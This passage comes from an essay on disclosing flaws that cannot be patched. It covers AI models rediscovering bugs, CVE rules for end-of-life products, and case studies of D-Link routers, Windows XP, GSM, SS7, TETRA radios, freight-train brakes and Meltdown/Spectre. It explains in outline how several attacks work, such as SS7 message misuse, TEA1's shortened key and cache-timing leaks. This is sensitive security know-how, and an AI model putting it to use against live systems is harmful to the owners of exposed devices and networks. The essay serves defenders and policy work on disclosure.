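*PROBE* (2026) measured overlap directly by running the same coding agent repeatedly on the same software and comparing each run with the other runs and with a reference set of bugs that humans had found. Across 28 types of bug, the runs matched one another a median of 6.3 times as closely as they matched the human set. The agreement extended to other models: another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug that the first agent missed in all nine of its runs, and an 87% chance of finding one that the first agent found every time.

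So r now varies between flaws. It is high for flaws that models find easily and may still be low for the rest, which is close to the fixed order of discovery that Rescorla set aside. A finder can roughly tell which kind a flaw is by running several current models on the same code, without hints, and counting how often they find it. Missing the flaw is weaker evidence than finding it, since next year's models may find it.

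In a May experiment reported in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three public models the files containing six bugs linked to Mythos Preview. In 54 attempts, the models found the intended bug six times, and four of those successes were on the same FreeBSD bug. They never found three of the six bugs. Each stage of an attempt was limited to 15 minutes and the whole experiment cost about $150, far less searching than Anthropic described. The paper calls one model Claude Opus 4.7 but lists an identifier dated May 2025, so the experiment may have used an older model. The results are good evidence against treating every AI-found flaw as public, but a weak guide to what a determined attacker can find now.

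Attackers do not need the best model either. In a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, leading open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to five months earlier, according to a summary in the disclosure policy newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Willy Tarreau had already argued that a determined searcher could run a small model several times and still find the bug (Willy, 2026).

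Most of this evidence comes from open-source programs with active maintainers, whereas unpatchable flaws are often in old closed products or in hardware. Missing source code gives less protection than it used to. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models searched compiled Windows code and submitted 248 findings that counted as unique for the model reporting them. Each of the three open-weight models found between 13 and 19, and the cheapest model cost $11 per unique bug. Old router firmware is also compiled code, so its r has probably risen. Finding a fault in a chip's circuits may take laboratory measurements, and these studies provide little evidence about such faults.

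A flaw's age does not protect it from discovery. Lbath and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 public vulnerability records and found that disclosures more than doubled in 2026, and that reports of severe bugs that had survived for a decade or longer became several times more frequent. A flaw that has gone unnoticed in a factory controller for 15 years is therefore less likely to stay hidden for another 15.

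### AI and the harm after publication

Some maintainers have concluded that secrecy is pointless for flaws found with AI. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, called them "pretty much by definition not secret", and the kernel's instructions now tell reporters to treat them as public, according to Tom's Hardware. Tarreau added that embargoes now harm security because users stay exposed until the maintainers act. Kernel maintainers act by merging a fix within days. When a flaw cannot be patched, the finder still has to estimate k and m, even if r is high.

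AI may be raising k as well. Rescorla cites a study in which break-ins stayed fairly rare while only a description of a flaw was available and rose sharply once attack tools circulated. Finders could therefore warn owners with only a modest increase in risk by publishing the description and withholding the exploit. Bagnall observed that language models now make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit, which reduces the benefit of withholding one and lets less skilled attackers join in. Even a short warning to owners could then cause some of the damage that a published exploit would.

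The public record does not yet show such an effect. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time between disclosure and attack, despite the surge in disclosures. But they measured speed, and k also depends on how many attackers join in and what they do. AI could also make private attackers more destructive, which would lower k by raising the harm under silence.

In the worked model, a rise in k can cancel the effect of a rise in r. If r goes from 0.057 to 0.5 and k stays at 1, the case for publishing becomes much stronger for both devices. If k also rises to about 1.7, the controller returns to its original threshold of 0.044. For the phone to return to its original threshold, k would have to reach about 3.6. More rediscovery therefore strengthens the case for publishing most for flaws in short-lived devices, where silence used to have the clearest advantage. For long-lived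 equipment, the answer depends more on how much a notice helps attackers.

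## Handling flaws in products that are no longer supported

Before publishing a flaw in an unsupported product, a finder needs to get it an entry in the public CVE catalogue, because the scanning tools that companies use to check their equipment refer to that catalogue. The finder should also check whether anyone can supply a patch, since even a maker that has said it will not may still be able to. If nobody can, the notice has to persuade owners to throw out a device that seems to work.

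### Getting a CVE identifier

Organisations called numbering authorities issue CVE identifiers, and many makers are the numbering authorities for their own products. These makers often issue the identifier when they publish the patch, so a flaw with no patch can go unnumbered. In November 2024, for example, D-Link announced that it would not patch a serious flaw in six discontinued router models, and SecurityWeek reported that the flaw had no identifier.

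Makers and other members of the CVE Program disagreed for years about whether such flaws belonged in the catalogue. The program's *End of Life Vulnerability Assignment Process* (2020) records both positions. Makers objected that they would have to assemble a team to test a product that customers should no longer be running. Other members replied that the flaws exist regardless, and that people who still run the products should know about them. Under the compromise, the maker gets the first chance to issue an identifier but cannot block one, and it does not have to investigate or repair anything.

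The finder first sends the maker proof of the flaw and an explanation of how it was found. If the maker declines to issue an identifier, it has to give a reason. The finder can then appeal to a numbering authority of last resort, such as MITRE. The authority confirms the refusal with the maker, lets each side respond to the other and then decides. It can issue an identifier even if nobody has validated the flaw. If the maker has stated in advance that it does not issue identifiers for flaws in old products, the finder can go straight to the authority of last resort.

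The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, add a time limit. Once a flaw is public, a maker that refuses to assign it a CVE number, or fails to answer within 72 hours, loses the first chance to do so. The programme then has 72 hours to get another authority to number the flaw, if it agrees that the flaw is real. Before publication, no such limit applies, and the finder must go through a dispute procedure if the maker denies that the flaw exists. Publishing first is therefore the quicker way to get a number when a maker is stubborn, which gives finders an awkward incentive. The entry needs a public page that describes the flaw, but the finder can send the proof privately to the numbering authority and does not have to publish an exploit.

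Entries for these products carry the tag "unsupported when assigned", which means the product had lost support before someone requested the identifier. Anyone who finds the entry through a scan knows not to wait for a patch. The tag applies only if every product in the entry is unsupported. When a flaw affects both old and current versions, they share one untagged entry, and the 2020 process lets the maker leave the old versions out of it. If the maker does so, the owner of an old version may read that the flaw affects only newer ones and conclude that the old one is safe.

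In January 2025, Node.js, an open-source program that runs JavaScript on servers, issued three CVE identifiers to mark its old versions as unsupported, without naming any particular flaw. Open Source Security (2025) pointed out that this broke the CVE rules, but also that there was no good central place to look up which software had lost support. The CVE Program rejected all three identifiers, and the current rules forbid issuing one only because a product has reached its end of life. Node.js now lists its unsupported releases as affected in each new entry. This probably overstates the danger in some cases, since an old release may lack the faulty code, but it is safer than leaving those releases out.

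### Microsoft's patches for Windows XP

Microsoft stopped supporting Windows XP in April 2014. On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, which locked a computer's files and demanded payment, spread to tens of thousands of machines, including some in British hospitals. It used an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had patched the underlying flaw in supported versions of Windows that March. Microsoft announced a free patch for XP and two other old versions in *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017), and called the step "highly unusual".

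The patch was already three months old. According to The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* (2017), data inside the files showed that Microsoft had built and signed them on 11 and 13 February. Microsoft still sold "custom support" for XP, and customers who paid for it had apparently received the patch earlier. Britain's National Health Service once had such a contract, priced at $200 per computer for the first year, $400 for the second and $800 for the third, but the government cancelled it after a year to save money. The flaw looked unpatchable to everyone without a contract only because Microsoft had decided not to give the patch away.

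There was a case for that decision. In Inquirer's *Microsoft withheld update that could have slowed WannaCry* (2017), a company spokesperson called custom support a stopgap and said that Microsoft would prefer customers to upgrade. Free patches give customers less reason to upgrade. The Register also conceded that many remaining XP machines, such as those attached to hospital scanners, might never have received the patch anyway.

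Microsoft patched unsupported versions again that June, and Firstpost's *Microsoft releases security patch for unsupported operating systems* (2017) reported that the company did not want this seen as a change of policy. It made another exception on 14 May 2019, before any known attack, when its *Prevent a worm by updating Remote Desktop Services (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) announced patches for XP and Windows Server 2003. The company expected attackers to write an exploit that could spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything, as WannaCry had. It still told owners to upgrade, because much of the security of later versions comes from architectural changes that it could not add to old ones.

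Later that month, Microsoft's *A reminder to update your systems to prevent a worm* (2019) cited reports that nearly a million computers connected directly to the internet were still vulnerable despite the patch. That number included computers running supported versions of Windows, so it does not show how many XP owners had not installed the patch.

Both flaws could turn one neglected computer into a threat to many others, and Microsoft said in 2017 that it made its exception to protect its customers as a whole. A finder who wants an exception should therefore show the maker what the flaw could do to people who do not own the product. The finder can also ask whether any customer still pays for updates, because the patch may already exist.

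### Patches from other people

A company such as 0patch may be willing to write the patch. HeroDevs' *Why a Post-End-of-Life CVE Is Different From a Normal Vulnerability* advertises the same service for .NET 6, an unsupported version of Microsoft's toolkit for building software. These firms need enough paying customers to cover the cost of the work. A widely used business product may have enough, but a cheap ten-year-old router almost certainly does not.

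For routers, the more likely substitute is community firmware, which volunteers write to replace the maker's software entirely. The best-known project, OpenWrt, supports many models. A finder can check whether it supports an affected model and, if so, name it in the advisory. This mostly helps owners who know what firmware is, because they have to install it themselves.

Abandoned open-source code is legally easier to repair because its licence allows anyone to publish a corrected version. Getting that version to existing users is harder, because their computers fetch updates from the old project's address. A new maintainer needs either control of that address or help from the Linux distributions and companies that package the code. The previous maintainer should be cautious about handing over control, since a stranger who receives it can send malicious code to every user.

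### How well D-Link's late patches worked

D-Link has also patched some products after their end of life. *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices* shows that the results were uneven. The researchers collected 894 unsupported models from D-Link, TP-Link and Netgear. Every week from June 2020 to May 2021, they used the search engine ZoomEye to count the devices still online. The last count was 2,166,088 devices across 159 models.

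They then looked for known flaws in D-Link's 433 unsupported models and found 294, affecting 125 models (29%). Those 125 models accounted for 1,172,443 of the 1,272,156 D-Link devices counted online, or 92%. Researchers had discovered 182 of the flaws after D-Link ended support for the products, and 68 of the 294 had no CVE identifier.

The device counts are rough. When the team sampled ZoomEye's results for ten models, only 24% to 70% were live devices of the right model. The weekly check the paper describes tested only whether something at the address answered. The 92% figure also includes every device of a vulnerable model, whatever firmware it runs. The trend is more informative than the totals. The number of devices online stayed about the same over the ten months, apart from a jump when the researchers added more models, and 40 of D-Link's unsupported models were still on sale on Amazon.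 Old routers may take far longer to disappear than their support dates suggest.

To find vulnerable models missing from official lists, the researchers examined patches that D-Link had issued after a product's end of life. They worked out what each patch had changed and searched other models' firmware for the same unrepaired code. They reported 97 vulnerable models from this search, 16 of them (16%) officially listed. However, they counted a model once for each flaw it had, and the search found only 49 distinct models.

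D-Link had issued 28 patches that worked and 17 that attackers could get around. All 17 were for a single flaw, which affected 21 models, and only four of those models received a patch that worked. D-Link patched 11 of the 15 models affected by another flaw, but only 2 of the 31 affected by a third. For one access point, the 2013 firmware contained a repair that was missing from the firmware D-Link issued in 2015.

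In 2020, the researchers bought a D-Link DIR-818LW router from Amazon, three years after D-Link had stopped supporting it. The two newest firmware updates would not install. One was identical to the update for a different hardware version of the router, so D-Link had probably uploaded the wrong file. On the newest firmware that did install, the researchers confirmed six flaws, five of them rated critical. None of the official lists of products affected by these flaws included the DIR-818LW, although public exploits for it existed.

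A late patch can put owners of similar models at greater risk. Attackers can compare the old and new firmware, as the researchers did, to find the flaw and then look for it in models that D-Link left unpatched. A finder who gets an exception for one model should press the maker to check every model that shares the code before releasing anything.

### D-Link's refusal in January 2026

In late 2025 attackers were exploiting a flaw in old D-Link equipment that let them in without a password. The Shadowserver Foundation recorded an attempt to exploit it on 27 November. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, reported the activity to D-Link on 16 December and issued the flaw's identifier itself on 5 January 2026. Its entry, *D-Link DSL/DIR/DNS Authentication Bypass via DNS Configuration Endpoint* (2026), carries the "unsupported when assigned" tag.

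A flaw in some discontinued D-Link routers lets an attacker change their DNS settings, which determine where a device goes when somebody types a web address. The attacker can then quietly redirect every computer and phone in the house to a false site. D-Link refused to issue a patch and told owners to retire and replace the devices, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Exploit Zero-Day in Discontinued D-Link Devices*. The products D-Link had confirmed as vulnerable had been out of support for more than five years.

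Owners had trouble finding out whether this advice applied to them. The Hacker News (2026) listed four models in January and quoted D-Link as saying there was "no reliable model number detection method" other than inspecting the firmware. By 25 May, VulnCheck's entry covered 17 models, including three network storage devices. The entry also has conflicting information about whether the flaw has been exploited. VulnCheck tagged it as exploited, but an assessment that CISA added on 20 January lists no exploitation. A company that ranks its repairs by CISA's field could therefore give this flaw too low a priority.

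D-Link ended support for the DSL-2640B, one of the first four models, in 2013 and declined to fix five new flaws in it in 2020. The 2021 measurement study still counted 125,907 of these devices online, so repeating the advice to replace them had evidently not removed them from people's homes. D-Link also knew that attackers had been hijacking the same settings on all four models between 2016 and 2019.

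### Wording the advisory

Owners need to be able to tell from the notice whether their device is affected. It should give the model number as it appears on the label, along with the hardware version, because D-Link patched version A of one router and left version B vulnerable to the same flaw. If the maker cannot say which models are affected, the notice should state that. The CVE rules allow an entry to mark a product's status as "unknown", so the finder can list similar models that nobody has tested.

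The notice should then state plainly that no patch will come and that the owner should stop using the device. For an invented router, it might read: "If the label under your router shows R100, version A or B, replace the router. Strangers can take control of it over the internet, and the maker will not fix it. Restarting it will not remove the problem."

The CVE Program suggests wording for makers that do not want to test an old product. The maker states that it cannot prove the flaw exists, but that anyone still running the product should remove or upgrade it. This lets the maker advise owners without investigating the flaw. However, an owner could take the opening admission as a reason to do nothing, so the instruction would be better placed first.

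D-Link's 2024 notice about the six routers gave the instruction clearly but ended by offering American owners 20% off a new D-Link model. Security Boulevard's *Here's Yet Another D-Link RCE That Won't be Fixed* (2024) mocked it as a sales pitch. The discount may have persuaded some people to replace the router, but a safety warning is easier to believe without an offer attached. A notice from a coordinator or a government agency avoids that problem.

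The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025) was written for people who may not know what firmware is. It advises them to replace an unsupported router if possible, and otherwise to switch off remote administration, which lets someone change the settings from outside the home. It adds that routers from 2010 or earlier probably no longer receive updates. This rule of thumb is easy to apply but misses many devices, such as the DIR-818LW, whose first firmware dates from 2014 and which D-Link stopped supporting three years later. A companion notice named 13 models, and HotHardware's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Weaponizing Old Routers, Consider One Of These Upgrades* reprinted the list.

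Businesses need slightly different advice, because they often cannot replace equipment the same day. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), written with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that state-backed attackers use unsupported devices at the boundary of a network, such as routers and firewalls, to get into newer systems. It advises organisations to keep a list of these devices with their support dates, replace them promptly, and run the last software version the maker issued until then. CISA has ordered US civilian agencies to manage such equipment, but the advice is voluntary for private companies.

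### The dispute over publishing exploits

Makers often prefer no publicity for flaws in old products. The CVE Program's 2020 document partly supports them, describing it as unethical to hunt for flaws in unsupported products to boost a professional reputation. This is a poor argument against telling owners, because a router is vulnerable whatever the finder's motives. It is a stronger argument against publishing a working exploit, which can bring the finder attention without giving most owners anything they can use.

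Exploits have a legitimate use when official lists are wrong. The team that bought the DIR-818LW used exploits to confirm six flaws that no list had linked to the router, and Tay and colleagues used published exploits to find hundreds more unacknowledged cases. Supporters of publication can also argue that attackers often already have the exploit. In the D-Link DNS case, attacks began at least 39 days before the CVE entry appeared.

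Criminals have a use for almost any router they can break into. They install software that passes other people's traffic through it and rent out access, so that fraud appears to come from an ordinary home. The FBI's 2025 alert describes malware called TheMoon, which searches for vulnerable routers, infects them without a password, and then uses them to search for more. The criminals sold access through two services, Anyproxy and 5Socks. Police appeared to have seized both services' web domains, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In March 2026 the FBI reported the takedown of another service, SocksEscort, which it believes had sold access to about 369,000 devices since 2020. It did not say how many of those devices were no longer supported.

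Closing a service that rents out infected routers does not repair the routers. Researchers first found TheMoon malware in 2014, and a new variant was infecting unsupported routers in 2025. A gang that already has a way to find and rent out routers can easily add a ready-made exploit for another model. Attacks can begin within days of a flaw's disclosure, as another SecurityWeek headline reported for an unpatched flaw in old D-Link storage devices.

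For home routers, it is usually better to publish the description and the list of affected models but withhold the exploit. The finder can still share the exploit privately with defenders, such as Shadowserver or the device owners' internet providers. The 2021 measurement study suggested that providers could watch for unsupported devices and block attacks on them. Withholding the exploit gains less time now that AI models can help write one, and almost none once attackers are using the flaw widely. The case for publishing the exploit is stronger for business equipment, because the owner may employ someone who can use it to test devices and disconnect any that are vulnerable.

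## Finding who can act when no one company owns the fix: GSM and SS7

D-Link could have repaired its old routers, but no single company can repair GSM, the digital mobile phone standard that networks began using in 1991, or SS7, the signalling system that the world's phone networks use to exchange calls and texts and to serve each other's roaming customers. A protocol is an agreement about what equipment will send and accept, so if a company changes only its own equipment, that equipment may no longer work with everyone else's.

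GSM encrypts the radio link between a phone and the nearest base station, and both ends need the same cipher. The phone lists the ciphers it supports and the network picks one. An operator can add a stronger cipher at any time, but removing the old one would cut off customers with old phones and visitors from abroad. A phone maker that removed the old cipher would cut off its customers in countries where the networks offer nothing better. So operators and phone makers add the new cipher and keep the old one.

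Keeping an old, weak cipher in use also weakens the protection of people with new phones, because GSM uses the same key with every cipher. Cryptographers showed in 2003 that an attacker posing as a base station could get a phone to use a weak cipher, work out the key, and then decrypt traffic that a stronger cipher had protected. The new cipher therefore gives full protection only after the old one is removed.

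### A5/1, from academic papers to public tables

The designers of A5/1, the stronger of GSM's two original ciphers, kept it secret, but researchers had reconstructed it by 1999. *Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC* (Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner, 2000) described an attack on the cipher, which then protected about 130 million customers in Europe. The best earlier attacks took roughly 1 to 35 trillion steps (2^40 to 2^45). The new attack did most of its computation once, in advance, and stored the results on disk. An ordinary PC could then find the key to a call in about a second from two minutes of the cipher's output, or in several minutes from two seconds of it. To get that output, however, an eavesdropper had to know the unencrypted content of part of the call.

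More papers followed, but operators kept using A5/1. In August 2009, Nohl and Krißler (2009) told a hacker camp in *Subverting the security base of GSM* that intelligence agencies already had tools to break A5/1. Another group had computed the necessary tables in 2008 but never released them. Three billion people used GSM by then, but nobody outside government could point to a working attack. Karsten Nohl organised volunteers to compute and publish a new set of tables to "publicly demonstrate that GSM uses insufficient encryption", as he put it in later slides. The finished tables filled about two terabytes.

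When Nohl presented the project in Berlin that December, a spokeswoman for the operators' trade body, the GSM Association (GSMA), called the attack "theoretically possible but practically unlikely", according to Techdirt's *GSM Encryption Cracked… GSMA's First Response?* (2009). The spokeswoman, Claire Cranton, also suggested that the work was illegal and said that no one else had broken the code since its adoption. The 2000 paper contradicts the last claim, unless Cranton meant an attack on live calls.

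The association had a better argument about practicality. *Hacker Breaks GSM Mobile Phone Code* (Gonsalves, 2009) quotes it as saying that the work was a "long way from being a practical attack". Nohl's team agreed that an eavesdropper would need more than the tables, which cannot pick up radio signals. But about a year later, in December 2010, Nohl and Sylvain Munaut demonstrated the interception of a GSM call with a few cheap, modified phones.

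A stronger cipher, A5/3, had existed since 2002, so operators did not need to develop a new one. Deutsche Telekom deployed it across its German network at the end of 2013, keeping A5/1 for older phones that could not use it. Four years had passed since Nohl's announcement, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had made phone tapping a political issue in Germany that summer. The tables probably helped, but the timing suggests that they were not enough alone.

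### SS7 and the networks that accept its messages

A better radio cipher does not fix the weaknesses in SS7. Engineers designed SS7 in the 1970s and 1980s for a small group of phone companies, many of them state monopolies, that knew one another. A network generally acts on a well-formed SS7 message without verifying who sent it. Hundreds of operators now have access, and some have rented it to outsiders.

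An operator cannot simply refuse messages from abroad, because when a customer travels to another country, the foreign network has to tell the home network where to send calls and get data from it to set up encryption. In December 2014, at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg, Tobias Engel and Nohl showed in separate talks that outsiders could misuse the same messages. Engel showed how to track phones and redirect their calls. Nohl showed that an eavesdropper who had recorded an encrypted call could request its key from the network, however strong the cipher was.

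Criminals used SS7 to rob German bank customers in January 2017. They had already stolen the customers' online banking passwords, but each transfer also needed a code that the bank sent by text message. The thieves redirected those texts through a foreign operator's network and emptied accounts. O2-Telefónica confirmed the attacks to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that May, more than two years after the Hamburg talks. The banks did not control SS7, but they could have protected these customers by sending the codes another way.

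Operators' main defence is to filter incoming messages, which GSMA guidance sorts into three groups. Messages in the first group should never arrive from another network, so an operator can block them. Those in the second should come only from a visiting customer's home network, so the operator can compare the sender with the customer's number. The third group is the hardest to filter. A foreign network legitimately sends these messages about a customer who is roaming there, so the operator has to judge whether the customer could really be in that country, for instance by checking where the phone was an hour earlier.

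An operator that installs a filter protects its own customers without having to wait for other operators. But filters can miss malicious requests. In July 2025 Enea, a company that sells filters, reported that a surveillance firm had been getting location requests past some operators' defences by encoding a phone's identity in an unusual way. Enea has a commercial interest in such findings, but it described the trick specifically enough for operators to test it.

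Regulators have also started to restrict access to SS7. In April 2025 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, banned operators from leasing out "global titles", the addresses that networks use to send and receive SS7 messages. The ban applied immediately to new leases and from April 2026 to most existing ones. It removes one source of access but cannot stop an operator in another country from renting out its own addresses. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission asked carriers in March 2024 to describe their SS7 defences, but the request did not oblige them to filter anything.

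### Choosing whom to tell

In 2009, Nohl had no obvious organisation to report to. The GSMA has run a disclosure programme since 2017, and its scope includes SS7. In a presentation on reporting mobile flaws, Zugenmaier and Compans (2022) advised finders to report a flaw in one company's product to that company, a flaw in a standard to the standards body, and a flaw that affects the whole industry to the GSMA. Many protocol flaws are in a standard and also affect the whole industry, so a finder can report them to both the standards body and the GSMA.

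According to GSMA (2025), the programme had considered more than 100 reports by June 2025 and acknowledged 53, three of them in the preceding year. A panel of experts assesses each report and suggests remedies. The experts work for GSMA members but serve in a personal capacity. This keeps the knowledge close to the networks, but their employers may have to pay for the remedies they recommend. The association doesn't publish how many networks made changes as a result, so the 53 acknowledgements show how many reports were useful but give little indication of how many led to repairs.

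GSMA excludes research that is already public, so a finder who gives a conference talk first can no longer report through its programme. The programme's rules come with a non-disclosure agreement for individuals (GSMA, 2020), so the finder should also ask about confidentiality terms before sending details.

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, has its own process and aims to resolve valid reports within 90 days, according to ETSI's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD)*. It can revise a document in that time, perhaps, but equipment in the field takes years to follow. A finder therefore needs to ask different parties for different things:

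| Who | What they can change | What to ask them for |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body | The protocol for new equipment | Dates for the new version and for withdrawing the old option |
| Trade association | What its members know and test | A warning to members, and a count of those that acted |
| Network operators | Their own ciphers, keys and filters | Steps they can take before the standard changes |
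| Regulator or national cyber agency | The duties of every operator | A deadline or an official notice |
| Organisations that use the network | How much they depend on it | A safer way to send codes or commands |

### Police radios and the owners nobody could find

TETRA is a radio standard that police, armed forces, railways and power companies use in more than 100 countries. ETSI standardised it in 1995, and manufacturers could see its ciphers only under a non-disclosure agreement. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), of the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, recovered several of the ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio.

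The researchers found five vulnerabilities in TETRA. The worst was in TEA1, a cipher for commercial users and for export. Its key is nominally 80 bits long, but one step in the computation reduces it to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys instead of about 1.2 million billion billion. An ordinary laptop could find the right one in roughly a minute, according to *TETRA Radio For Critical Comms Is Vulnerable, Researchers Show* (2023) by NLnet, the Dutch foundation that funded the research. An attacker could then listen to security staff at a port or an airport. Some electricity companies also send commands to substations over TETRA, so the attacker might be able to open circuit breakers.

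Midnight Blue first contacted the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre on 14 December 2021. The centre arranged meetings with police, intelligence services, ETSI and manufacturers in January 2022 and sent them a detailed preliminary advisory on 2 February. The centre's guidelines allow six months for hardware flaws, but the public learned of these flaws on 24 July 2023, 587 days after the first contact.

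Midnight Blue's *TETRA:BURST* gives an unusually clear reason for ending the embargo. TETRA networks belong to thousands of separate organisations, and nobody keeps a full list, so the centre could not identify or reach every owner privately. Owners needed as much time as possible, and those the centre missed would hear of the danger only from public news. The researchers published a general warning in July and the technical details on 9 August, but withheld the attack code altogether.

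Owners could act on the warning. Some of the flaws had firmware patches, and for TEA1 the advice was to add end-to-end encryption, which protects a message all the way between two radios, or to assume that anybody could be listening. Keeping quiet about this sort of flaw is especially dangerous because recording TEA1 traffic leaves no trace, so an owner could never have discovered the problem by noticing an attack.

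ETSI (2023) denied that TEA1 contained a backdoor and said that export controls had determined the strength of its encryption. Midnight Blue agrees that export rules were probably the cause. Whether the weakness was a backdoor or a result of export rules matters less to an electricity company that believed it had an 80-bit key and was never clearly warned otherwise. ETSI also said it had begun improving the standard before the researchers came forward, though their disclosure may have sped up the work. It released new ciphers in October 2022, during the embargo.

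Publication had a clearer effect on secrecy. ETSI's TETRA committee agreed in October 2023 to publish all the radio-link ciphers. ETSI announced the decision the following month, and the committee's chair, Brian Murgatroyd, invited academics to review the ciphers. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, a later academic study of one of them, notes that ETSI published the ciphers only after the Dutch team had reverse-engineered them.

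Outside review was still needed. ETSI's committee declared in *Terrestrial Trunked Radio and Critical Communications Evolution (TCCE) Activity Report 2023* (2023) that all the vulnerabilities had mitigations. Two years after the first disclosure, and following a six-month embargo, Midnight Blue disclosed six more problems. One was that ETSI's fix for a serious 2022 flaw did not work, as Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) reported. Midnight Blue had recommended installing the patch in 2023, so owners who followed that advice had spent two years believing they were safe from the attack.

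Another finding resembled an earlier problem in GSM. Some operators had responded to the TEA1 flaw by adding a stronger cipher but keeping TEA1 so that old radios could still connect. Because both ciphers used the same network key, an attacker could recover the key through TEA1 and then read traffic encrypted with the stronger cipher. Operators had to switch TEA1 off completely and replace every network key.

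Even the end-to-end encryption that ETSI had recommended could be weak. Midnight Blue examined one maker's version and found an option that cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits. ETSI replied that this encryption was not part of its standard, according to The Hacker News (2025). A separate industry group, The Critical Communications Association, writes the specifications for it. A standards body may recommend a defence that it has no power to repair, so a finder has to ask who maintains each layer. The Hacker News reported that only one of the six problems was due to get a patch.

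### Twenty years of reports about train brakes

The flaw in the radio link to the rear brakes of American freight trains, CVE-2025-1727, involved far fewer parties: the Association of American Railroads (AAR) and three manufacturers. The finders easily identified the right people but failed for years to persuade them.

Neil Smith reported the flaw to ICS-CERT in 2012, and together they tried for several years to get the AAR to fix it. In 2016 the *Boston Review* published an article based on Smith's account, which accused the railways of neglecting security. Morris (2016) reported in *Railroad Association Denies Smart Train Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the AAR's Tom Farmer called the article full of inaccuracies. Farmer said that hackers had never derailed a freight train and that a national laboratory, which he would not name, had been working with the industry for almost five years. The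 article's broad accusation had made it easy for the AAR to respond in general terms, and the argument, as Morris reported it, was about the industry's openness and its newer train-control networks, not the brake link.

Eric Reuter's 2018 conference talk was specific, but it did not get the AAR to act either. Smith submitted the findings again in 2024, this time to CISA. According to Smith, the AAR's head of information security dismissed the matter because the devices and protocol were "end of life", although railways were still using them every day. Smith also wrote on X, as Cybersecurity Dive (2025) reported, that the AAR walked away from talks with CISA more than once. The AAR did not answer the publication's questions, so this account gives only Smith's side.

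The AAR chose a new protocol in spring 2025, before CISA published its advisory in July, so the advisory itself cannot have caused the choice. The prospect of a government notice may have prompted it, or the railways may have been ready to replace ageing devices anyway. Smith did not expect the new equipment before 2027.

The notice gave railways little to do in the meantime, because CISA recommended firewalls and keeping control systems off the internet, and neither stops a radio signal sent from beside the track. Publication helped TETRA owners defend themselves, but for the trains it mainly put pressure on the AAR. That makes the public details harder to justify, since attackers could use them for years before the railways had a remedy. CISA knew of no attacks on the American system, but SecurityWeek noted in its report on the flaw that somebody halted 20 trains in Poland in 2023 by broadcasting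 simple radio commands.

### Deciding that the industry has had long enough

Operators have good reasons to ask for confidentiality. They cannot replace a national radio network in 90 days, and switching off an old cipher too early could leave an ambulance crew unable to call for help. SS7 filters work best before attackers know which messages get through. Researchers cannot withdraw published tables or attack tools if the upgrade takes longer than planned. An outside researcher may not know what else protects the system, and a test on a moving train could kill somebody.

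These arguments support a long embargo while people are working on the problem. They justified most of the 19 months in the TETRA case, when the Dutch centre was passing on advice and manufacturers were preparing patches, but they do not justify the AAR's delay. Smith and Reuter each rediscovered the train flaw within 13 years of the first report. That is about 0.15 rediscoveries a year, more than twice the RAND figure, and it leaves out anyone who found the flaw and kept quiet. The sample is tiny, but it shows that the AAR could not count on the flaw staying secret.

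A finder should therefore agree a review date at the start and extend it only for progress that others can verify, such as a published draft of the new standard or a completed filter trial. If the responsible body refuses to set dates, or insists on a demonstration that would endanger the public, the finder can treat that as a refusal to act and go to the regulator or national cyber agency. Either can warn operators the finder does not know, and an industry will find an official notice harder to dismiss than a conference talk.

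The finder also has to consider who benefits from delay. Governments helped specify TETRA's security and controlled the export of its ciphers. Nohl and Krißler believed intelligence agencies were already exploiting A5/1. An agency that listens to other countries' radios may want the flaw to stay, while officials who protect its own country's networks want it fixed. Reporting to more than one country's cyber agency lowers the chance that a single government will quietly hold up the warning, but it also means more people could leak it.

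If nobody with authority will commit to a date, publication is justified once it would let owners protect themselves or put pressure on a named body that can change the protocol. The TETRA timetable is a good model, with a plain warning first, then the technical details, and no attack code. The right amount of cryptographic detail depends on what else an attacker would need, as later disputes over car keys and smart cards show. The warning should identify the committee that controls the standard, the measures operators can take now, and any old option they must eventually switch off.

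## Preparing defences before publishing a processor or memory flaw

Nobody can change the circuits of a processor that has already left the factory, but software can often make a flaw in them harder to exploit. The makers of chips, operating systems and cloud services may need to work together in secret for months to write that software. The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre in 2017 and 2018 is the best-documented attempt to do this. Rowhammer, a memory flaw that researchers published openly in 2014, makes a useful comparison because attackers have repeatedly found ways round the defences against it.

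### How Meltdown and Spectre leak secrets

While a modern processor waits for slow memory, it guesses which instructions will come next and starts running them. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache, a small store much faster than main memory. An attacker can time memory accesses to see what is in the cache, and so work out the secret the discarded instructions were handling.

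Meltdown breaks the barrier between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system. On vulnerable processors, including Intel's, a program could request kernel memory it had no right to read, and the processor would briefly work with the data before refusing the request. With Spectre, the attacker manipulates the processor's guesses so that another program exposes its own secrets through work the processor then discards. Spectre affects more kinds of processor, but CERT/CC's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018) rates it harder to exploit, because the attack has to fit the victim's software, while Meltdown code works almost anywhere.

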